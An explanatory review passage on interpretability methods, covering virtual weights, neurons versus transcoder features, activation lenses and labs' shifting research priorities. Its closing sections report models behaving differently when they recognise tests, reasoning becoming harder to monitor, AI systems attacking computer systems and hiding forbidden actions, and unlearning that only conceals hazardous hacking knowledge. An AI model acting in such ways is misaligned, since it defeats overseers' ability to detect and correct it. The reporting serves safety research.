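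Ameisen and colleagues found this pattern in their 18-layer model. Many of the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes names of games led to features with no clear connection to games. They also sampled 1,000 features from their addition graphs and checked which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Even above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share of the positive weights joined features that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together in rarer texts, but many of the weights probably never affect the model's output.

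### Correcting for features that never meet

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the source is active when the target is. Ameisen and colleagues call their version target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

TWERA = *V* × average(*a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / average(*a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₛ and *a*ₜ are the activations of the source and the target, and the averages are over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted by the target's activation. This weighting gives less influence to the target's weak activations, which are often polysemantic.

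Suppose the target is active on only two tokens in a sample, with activations of 1 and 3. Four possible sources might compare as follows:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activations on the two tokens | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related concept | 0.2 | 2 and 4 | 0.7 |
| Unrelated concept | 0.9 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Feature active on most tokens | 0.02 | 50 and 50 | 1 |
| Feature that suppresses the target | −5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

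The correction removes the accidental connection in the second row. For the feature for names of games, it also removed connections to many unrelated concepts and kept those to a similar feature and a feature for ultimate frisbee.

The last two rows show TWERA's weaknesses. A tiny virtual weight can top the list because its source is often active, and Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights had high TWERA values. The ranking then reflects which features are active together more than how the model connects them. TWERA also misses suppression, because a source that reliably prevents a target from activating is never active at the same time as that target.

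### The wiring for addition

Another remedy is to study only features active on one narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues returned to their 10,000 addition prompts and kept the features active on at least ten of them. For their 18-layer model, they published the connections between 2,931 features prominent on such sums.

Within this set, most connections made sense and followed the same pattern as the graph for 36 + 59, but with more inputs. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 get input from the lookup feature for 7 and 8 as well as the one for 6 and 9. Almost no feature represented the whole answer until the last few layers, so the model seems to combine partial answers on other sums too.

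Addition is an unusually favourable case because researchers can run every possible input and plot exactly when a feature is active. When they had only read texts, they mislabelled several features. For example, they thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next. Nobody can list every possible input for a topic such as refusal, but the method had some success there too. Features for requests to cause harm got input from features for particular kinds of harm.

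### Harmful weights in a one-layer model

Neither remedy shows whether a particular connection helps the model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tested this in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP and wrote out all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. This gave about 331 million weights, over 100 times the model's parameter count.

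The first example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Because both ends of the connection are tokens, the example doesn't depend on a learned dictionary, and a badly trained transcoder can't be the cause.

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse:

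effectiveness = ½ × average of Var(*a*)

where *a* is the list of the weight's contributions to the logits and the variance weights each token by its probability. If a weight adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3, its effectiveness on that input is about 0.1. If a weight adds 5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.00001, its effectiveness is about 0.0001. The second weight is five times as large but hardly matters, because the token is so unlikely. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is of this kind. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN", and ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T".

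Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so a weight's size did not reliably indicate which kind it was. A feature for Chinese text had large weights that were clearly helpful, but the largest weights of a feature for word endings in French and other European languages promoted Arabic script. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but moderately effective weights were still a mix of both kinds.

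Some connections are also misleading because other inputs cancel them. One feature is active on newlines in code, and its largest direct inputs come from token positions, but a second set of position inputs, which arrives through attention, almost exactly cancels them. The feature is selective because spaces and other whitespace tokens suppress it, so a list of its strongest positive inputs would give the wrong explanation.

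Removing the least effective 70% of all weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. When the researchers kept only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, performance got much worse. A better way of finding harmful weights probably wouldn't help much, because in a random sample of 7,765 weights, nearly half were helpful on average.

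A more hopeful estimate is that about 2.4% of the weights, or around 8 million, account for 90% of the total helpfulness, though this ignores how weights interact when many are removed together. Turner and colleagues suspect that tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a compact description, and that something like parts of speech might need fewer connections. The model was still improving when they stopped training it, so a better-trained one might have a different share of harmful weights. Interference explains only part of why global wiring is hard to read.

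### Quantities that lie on a curve

The choice of units is also a problem when a model represents a quantity. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model must track how many characters the line already contains, although it receives tokens of varying lengths. The researchers found that it represents this count as a position along a curve in a few dimensions of the residual stream. As with the circle of weekdays, a dictionary divides the curve among several features, each of which is active over a range of counts.

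A simplified version shows why a curve is useful. If the count were a position along a straight line, its dot product with any direction would only rise or only fall as the count increased. A neuron could then detect "more than 40 characters" in one step, but not "about 40". Now suppose each character moves the count 2 degrees around a circle of radius 1. A feature whose encoder vector points to the position for 40, with a threshold of 0.9, is active only within about 26 degrees of that position, so it covers counts from 28 to 52. Four such features could cover every count from 0 to 80.

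In an attribution graph, going from 45 characters to 60 would look like one concept disappearing and another taking its place, although in the model a point has moved a little further along the same curve. Even if every feature were labeled correctly, the graph would not show the simple rule that connects the features.

The difference matters most when the model compares two quantities. To detect the end of a line, Haiku compares the current count with the line's usual width, which it also represents along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this by rotating one curve relative to the other, so that the query and key match best when the count is a certain distance short of the width. If four features cover each curve, QK attributions would show up to 16 feature pairs, even though the head applies a single rotation.

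Describing the curve itself gives a shorter explanation, but researchers must already know which quantity to measure. For character counts, they can average the activation vectors at each count. Features can help when nobody has thought of measuring the quantity, since a family of features with neighbouring ranges is a clue that the model may be using a curve. The features for approximate sums in Haiku's addition may be such a family.

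### Features that are not active

A feature can also matter because it is inactive. For example, when Haiku invents a paper, its "can't answer" features are suppressed. An ordinary attribution graph includes only active features, so it omits these.

Ameisen and colleagues can add an inactive feature to a graph if they already suspect that it matters. They found the "can't answer" features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about the unknown Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active for at least one of the questions. This method requires a second prompt that differs from the first in the right way, so researchers need a good guess about the mechanism to choose it.

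They also suggest ablating active features and recording which inactive ones switch on, which requires no such guess. But this could miss a feature that several others suppress. If a feature's other inputs add up to 3 and two suppressing features each subtract 4, ablating only one of them leaves the total at −1, so the feature stays inactive. Ablating pairs would find it, but 1,000 active features form nearly half a million pairs.

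## Choosing between learned features, the model's own neurons and other readings

Some of the gaps in the graphs come from the learned features themselves. For example, a dictionary cuts a smooth curve into pieces, and its overlapping directions produce connections that the model never uses. Researchers accepted these flaws because they believed that nobody could read a model's own neurons. In 2026 several groups reported that neurons are far more usable than researchers had thought, at least in recent models. Anyone who wants to trace the Dallas prompt can now train a dictionary, use the model's own neurons, or read the activations without either.

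### The evidence for learned features

The belief rested largely on two results from 2023. In the blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues, the median score on the 14-point scale was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues compared the accuracy of replacement models built from transcoders and from neurons, setting weakly active neurons to zero. At the same sparsity, the neurons left more of the MLP output unexplained and changed the model's predictions more, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

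*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, repeated this on Gemma 3 4B. Keeping only the most active neurons gave a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Weak activations can matter this much because they add up. A thousand neurons that each add 0.01 in the same direction contribute 10 together, while one strong neuron might contribute 3.

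### Neurons with two poles

The neurons in most current open models differ from the simple ones described at the start. In a gated MLP, each neuron takes two dot products with its input vector, *g* (the gate) and *u*, and computes

*a* = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU that is close to *g* when *g* is large and close to zero when *g* is very negative. If *g* is 3 and *u* is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If *u* is −2 instead, it is about −5.7. If *g* is −3 and *u* is 2, the gate is almost closed and the activation is only about −0.3.

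The MLP multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. A negative activation therefore adds a vector in the opposite direction, so a neuron can have one role when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Researchers call the positive and negative sides the neuron's poles.

When the gate is open, the activation is roughly

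*g* × *u* = ¼[(*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²]

so the positive pole responds mainly to the sum of the neuron's two input vectors and the negative pole mainly to their difference. Each pole thus has one direction that it reads and one that it writes, like a transcoder feature. Anyone who ignores the sign will find neurons that seem to mean two unrelated things. This can't explain the low scores of 2023, though, since the models in those studies had ordinary neurons without gates.

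### Circuits made of neurons

Marks and colleagues found circuits for subject–verb agreement in which fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for behavior that about 1,500 neurons could not fully account for. Arora and colleagues attributed much of this gap to two choices of method.

Earlier comparisons treated each entry in the MLP's output vector as a neuron, although that vector's axes are as arbitrary as the residual stream's. Using the MLP's hidden units instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

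The researchers also replaced integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep models, with a method called RelP. Like the local replacement model, RelP holds the attention weights and rescaling factors fixed. It also treats the nonlinear part of each gate as a constant and halves the credit given to each input of a product. For example, if a neuron multiplies 3 by 2, the usual calculation credits each input with the whole result of 6, for a total of 12. RelP credits each input with 3, for a total of 6.

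They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of sentence, choosing neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and evaluating them on 40 others. They set every neuron outside the circuit to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb survived:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − no circuit) / (whole model − no circuit)

If the whole model scores "are" 4 logits above "is", the circuit alone scores it 3.8 above, and a model with everything averaged scores the two equally, the faithfulness is 0.95. A reverse test averaged only the circuit's neurons to see whether the difference disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, which made the neuron circuits about as sparse as circuits of autoencoder features.

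The comparison did not include cross-layer transcoders, and agreement between subject and verb is a simple task. A short list of neurons may also be hard to interpret, because a researcher can identify the 200 neurons that matter without knowing what any of them represents. The repeat of the Dallas experiment is more informative on this point. Small groups of neurons in the conversation-tuned Llama 3.1 8B performed recognisable steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

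### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that graphs of neurons and graphs of transcoder features often contained nearly the same nodes. They define a "neuron feature" as a transcoder feature whose encoder vector and decoder direction both closely match those of a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They looked for these in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

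In the late layers, neuron features often made up half or more of all feature activations. For the Gemma 3 models, the share rose from 58% at 1 billion parameters to 83% at 27 billion, although neuron features were only 6% to 37% of the dictionary. The early layers had few neuron features. The share also depends on how the transcoder was trained. It was only 13% to 25% in TopK transcoders that the researchers trained themselves for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

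Neuron features also made up most of the features that recurred across training runs. Of about 65,000 features in one transcoder, 13,000 had a close match in a second transcoder trained with a different random seed, and 9,600 of those were neuron features. When the dictionary was enlarged to a million features, only 22,000 had a match, about as many as the 20,480 neuron poles the layer already has.

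A third test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's, as Olah's training penalty does. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for the full transcoder, the same for its neuron features alone, and only 0.05 for all its other features together. This test somewhat favours neuron features, because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from neurons. Olah's caution against copying the side effects of superposition also applies. Even so, 0.05 is very low for features meant to replace the MLP's computation.

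The paper's direct comparisons do not all favour neurons:

| Test | Strongest neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Better, after a correction | Worse |
| Reconstructing the MLP output | Worse | Better |
| Detecting known concepts | Equal or better | Equal or worse |
| Active on a chosen two-word phrase | Almost 0% of phrases | 75.6% of phrases |
| Interpretability of the strongest activations | About equal | About equal |
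| Interpretability across the whole range | Worse | Better |

The correction in the first row is a trained matrix applied to the neurons' combined output, so the winning replacement model isn't made only of the model's own parts. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, the phrase test took the text that most strongly activated the best feature or neuron and checked whether that feature or neuron was active on the pair. Transcoders clearly find something here that single neurons lack, though the researchers aren't sure that the model itself represents these phrases as units.

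Neurons in Gemma 4 26B A4B matched 20.1% of the phrases, more than in any of the ordinary models. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many smaller ones and uses only a few for each token. Such a model can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

Features may also separate meanings that neurons combine. When asked to translate the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three polysemantic neurons at layer 22 and none that was specific to red. The transcoder had features for red that each combined two to four neurons. It would therefore give a clearer explanation of this prompt, provided that later layers also use these combinations.

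### What "one job" means

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata on 15 October 2026, makes the boldest claim. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure.

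Cammarata also rejects superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons. Superposition would make the grouping of concepts on a neuron arbitrary, whereas he thinks that neurons mostly grow by adding cases related to those they already cover, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

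His best evidence comes from image models. The neuron for cat faces and car fronts, the first section's standard example of polysemanticity, belongs to a network called InceptionV1. Cammarata thinks it detects a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

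When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer went from almost none to 99% or more. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions responded to broader categories, such as all cars, rather than to several unrelated things. This fits poorly with the superposition hypothesis, which predicts more mixing when neurons are scarce. But the result may not hold for language models, which have a much broader task than image classifiers.

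The number of neurons with a single job depends on what counts as a single job, since almost any collection of inputs has something in common if the description is broad enough. The V shape is a good description because it predicts responses to things nobody had in mind when proposing it, such as the corner of a pool table. "Recursive generalization" is less predictive. Someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would never guess that it responds to "do it yourself". The chain of generalizations explains how the neuron came to respond to both, but it doesn't give the rule a safety audit needs for predicting what the neuron will do on new text.

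Weak activations raise the same problem. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these as related and says that including weak activations mostly adds related things rather than making a neuron unreadable. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but that figure covers strong activations and small samples. Shabalin and Piotrowski got a less favourable result with an automatic test. Neurons matched transcoder features on their strongest activations but did worse when the test included weaker ones.

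### Comparing the figures of 2023 and 2026

The figures of 0 out of 14 and 90% measure different things, so they don't show a complete reversal. In 2023 the rater scored intervals from the whole range of each neuron's activations, in a one-layer model with only 512 neurons. The 2026 audit covers a model with 32 billion parameters, treats each pole separately, and gives most weight to strong activations. The 2023 figure of 1.7% came from automatic scoring by GPT-4, while the 2026 audit used far better AI tools.

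The nearest comparison to a direct one uses GPT-2 XL, the model in the OpenAI project. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons. In a sample that size, chance would shift the result by only about 4 percentage points either way. The increase from 1.7% is therefore real in the sense that someone with modern tools can describe many more neurons in the same network. But it reflects both better tools and a different definition of success, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, makes a similar objection to the jump from 1.7% to 90%, although he considers the work important.

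Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told reporters that the essay is too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He also worries that labelling every neuron correctly could still miss what neurons do in combination. In an example that Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects might be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

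Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a reason to want replications from people without a stake in them. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

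### Descriptions that predict a neuron's behaviour

Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, using measures that do not depend on what counts as a single job.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero on each run, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its strongest activations, and researchers lose little by concentrating on those. But many activations still remain. In a layer with 10,240 neurons, like the one Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, 7.8% would be about 800 neurons per token, while a transcoder might have 64 active features.

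They then sorted each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the model handles them the same way. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. Counting a neuron's jobs by mode is better than counting them by similarity between texts, because modes depend on what the model does rather than on what a reader finds similar. "One job" then describes the neuron's computation, so a neuron could have one job and still be hard to name.

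Finally, research agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used the descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the other passages were random text.
- It predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predicted values in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
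- It wrote new texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least impressive of the three because random text is an easy comparison. The description "San Francisco" would score well even for a neuron that responded only to the Golden Gate Bridge. The repair test is harder to pass with a vague description because the predicted values have to be good enough for the model to use. But the test covers only strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

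A neuron with several meanings can still be useful. *NeuronScope* (2026) treats many neurons as polysemantic, splits each one's activations into groups and has language models describe each group. In three open models, these descriptions predicted activations better than a single description per neuron did. Unlike dictionary training, the approach needs no new directions, but someone still has to decide where to divide the groups.

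### Neurons as tools for safety work

A third piece of evidence comes from practical tasks. On 23 November 2026, two researchers at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, described experiments with neurons as detectors and steering vectors. A companion post had examined three objections to neurons, and they summarise its findings:

- Neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once.
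- Neurons in different layers write in roughly the same set of directions.
- Facts are spread over many neurons, but in a way that researchers can interpret.

The first of these is about a neuron's output, so several unrelated inputs could still activate the same neuron. The third means that a researcher looking for a single fact should expect to find a group of neurons, much like a supernode.

For the practical tests, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons from their descriptions and the texts that activated them most strongly, without any labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. Steering with the chosen neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Dictionary features also did worse than probes at detection, but using neurons avoids having to train a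 dictionary first.

Neurons are especially useful for comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because each neuron in the new model has a counterpart in the old one. A dictionary trained on the original model might not fit the changed one, and training two dictionaries can produce the false differences described earlier. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in this way to help an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in fine-tuned models. They also examined models that had supposedly forgotten hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

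### What is left of superposition

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things, so superposition could exist elsewhere in the model even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the layers before it have neurons. If nearly every neuron had its own job, and later layers used each neuron's output separately, the stream would have to carry those outputs along overlapping directions. Clean neurons would then be an argument for superposition in the stream. Cammarata's evidence counts against neurons being arbitrary mixtures, but it bears much less on how the stream stores their outputs. Shabalin and Piotrowski likewise doubt that dictionary training can resolve superposition within one MLP, but are cautiously optimistic about superposition across layers.

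A neuron is a natural unit only inside an MLP. The residual stream has no units of its own, so researchers who want to know what it contains at a given point need learned directions or some other way of reading it.

### Reading activations as words

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads the stream without dividing it into features or neurons. It comes from Anthropic's July 2026 work on verbalizable representations, which are those a model can put into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain how it works and how they improved it. Researchers calculate the Jacobian, which measures how the model's output responds to small changes in the activation vector at one layer, and average it over many token positions to get one matrix per layer. Applying this matrix to an activation vector gives a list of tokens that the vector tends to promote later on.

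The average is sensitive to noise. Suppose two positions give responses of 0.8 and 0.6 for a certain direction, and a third, outlying position gives −5. The average is −1.2, which has the wrong sign. Without the third position, it is 0.7. The improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activation vectors into clusters, calculates a matrix for each cluster and combines the matrices with learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. In the researchers' tests, the new lens more reliably revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. They present the work as an early result rather than a finished paper.

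A lens takes little effort to use, and its output is already in words. But a list of tokens poorly describes a concept that has no short name, and one average matrix can't capture an effect that depends heavily on context. A lens also doesn't show which parts of the model put a concept into the vector.

Other researchers have a language model describe the activations in sentences. Activation Oracles are language models trained to answer questions about their own activations (listed under December 2025 in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*). A researcher can ask about anything, including a goal or intention that would take many features to express.

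A verbal description of an activation can be fluent but false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical forum post, objects that nobody can trace such a description to a particular part of the activation, and that the describing model can hallucinate the thought a researcher hopes to monitor. A sum of feature directions at least has visible parts and a measurable error. Researchers have to test a verbal description in some other way, for instance by steering the model and checking whether its behaviour changes as the description implies.

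On the Dallas prompt, a J-lens could quickly show whether a vector halfway through the model promotes "Texas". An Activation Oracle could answer a question about which state the vector represents. Tracing how the MLPs get from Dallas to Texas requires units that act on one another. In the late layers of a recent model, neurons are now a reasonable first choice for this, since they need no training and leave no reconstruction error. Learned features remain more useful in early layers, for rare and specific concepts, and for finding unexpected contents in the residual stream.

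### What the laboratories chose

Two of the laboratories that did most to develop dictionaries have moved away from the goal that dictionaries were meant to serve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and now works directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

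One reason was their experience with sparse autoencoders, which they had worked on for much of 2024. They had measured progress by the balance between sparsity and reconstruction error. That balance improved, but the team could not tell how much a lower error mattered or how low it needed to be. They learned more from practical tasks, such as the comparison with probes. They now want every project to have a "proxy task", a measurable problem on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and probing, and designing new ones only after those have failed.

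Their main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of evaluation, the rate rose to about 8%. This result was useful even though the researchers didn't know how the model detects a test.

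The team does not claim that more ambitious work is useless, and less than three weeks later Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, the largest open collection of dictionaries. Some readers still thought the change was a mistake. One commented that nobody can predict which discoveries will matter most, and that Newton and Darwin would have done badly if they had chosen their subjects by expected impact within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also argues that if every method must immediately beat simple baselines, the methods that survive will be those that improve a metric rather than those that produce understanding.

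Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly worked on decomposing models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year it had shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason he gives is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers would then need methods that read the activations directly to find what the text leaves out. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden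 actions. Investigations of these incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Anthropic is still working on dictionaries. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and presented a new kind that averages over whole turns of a conversation. For an investigator who wants to know what a model was doing over a long exchange, this may be more useful than a graph of how it chose one token.
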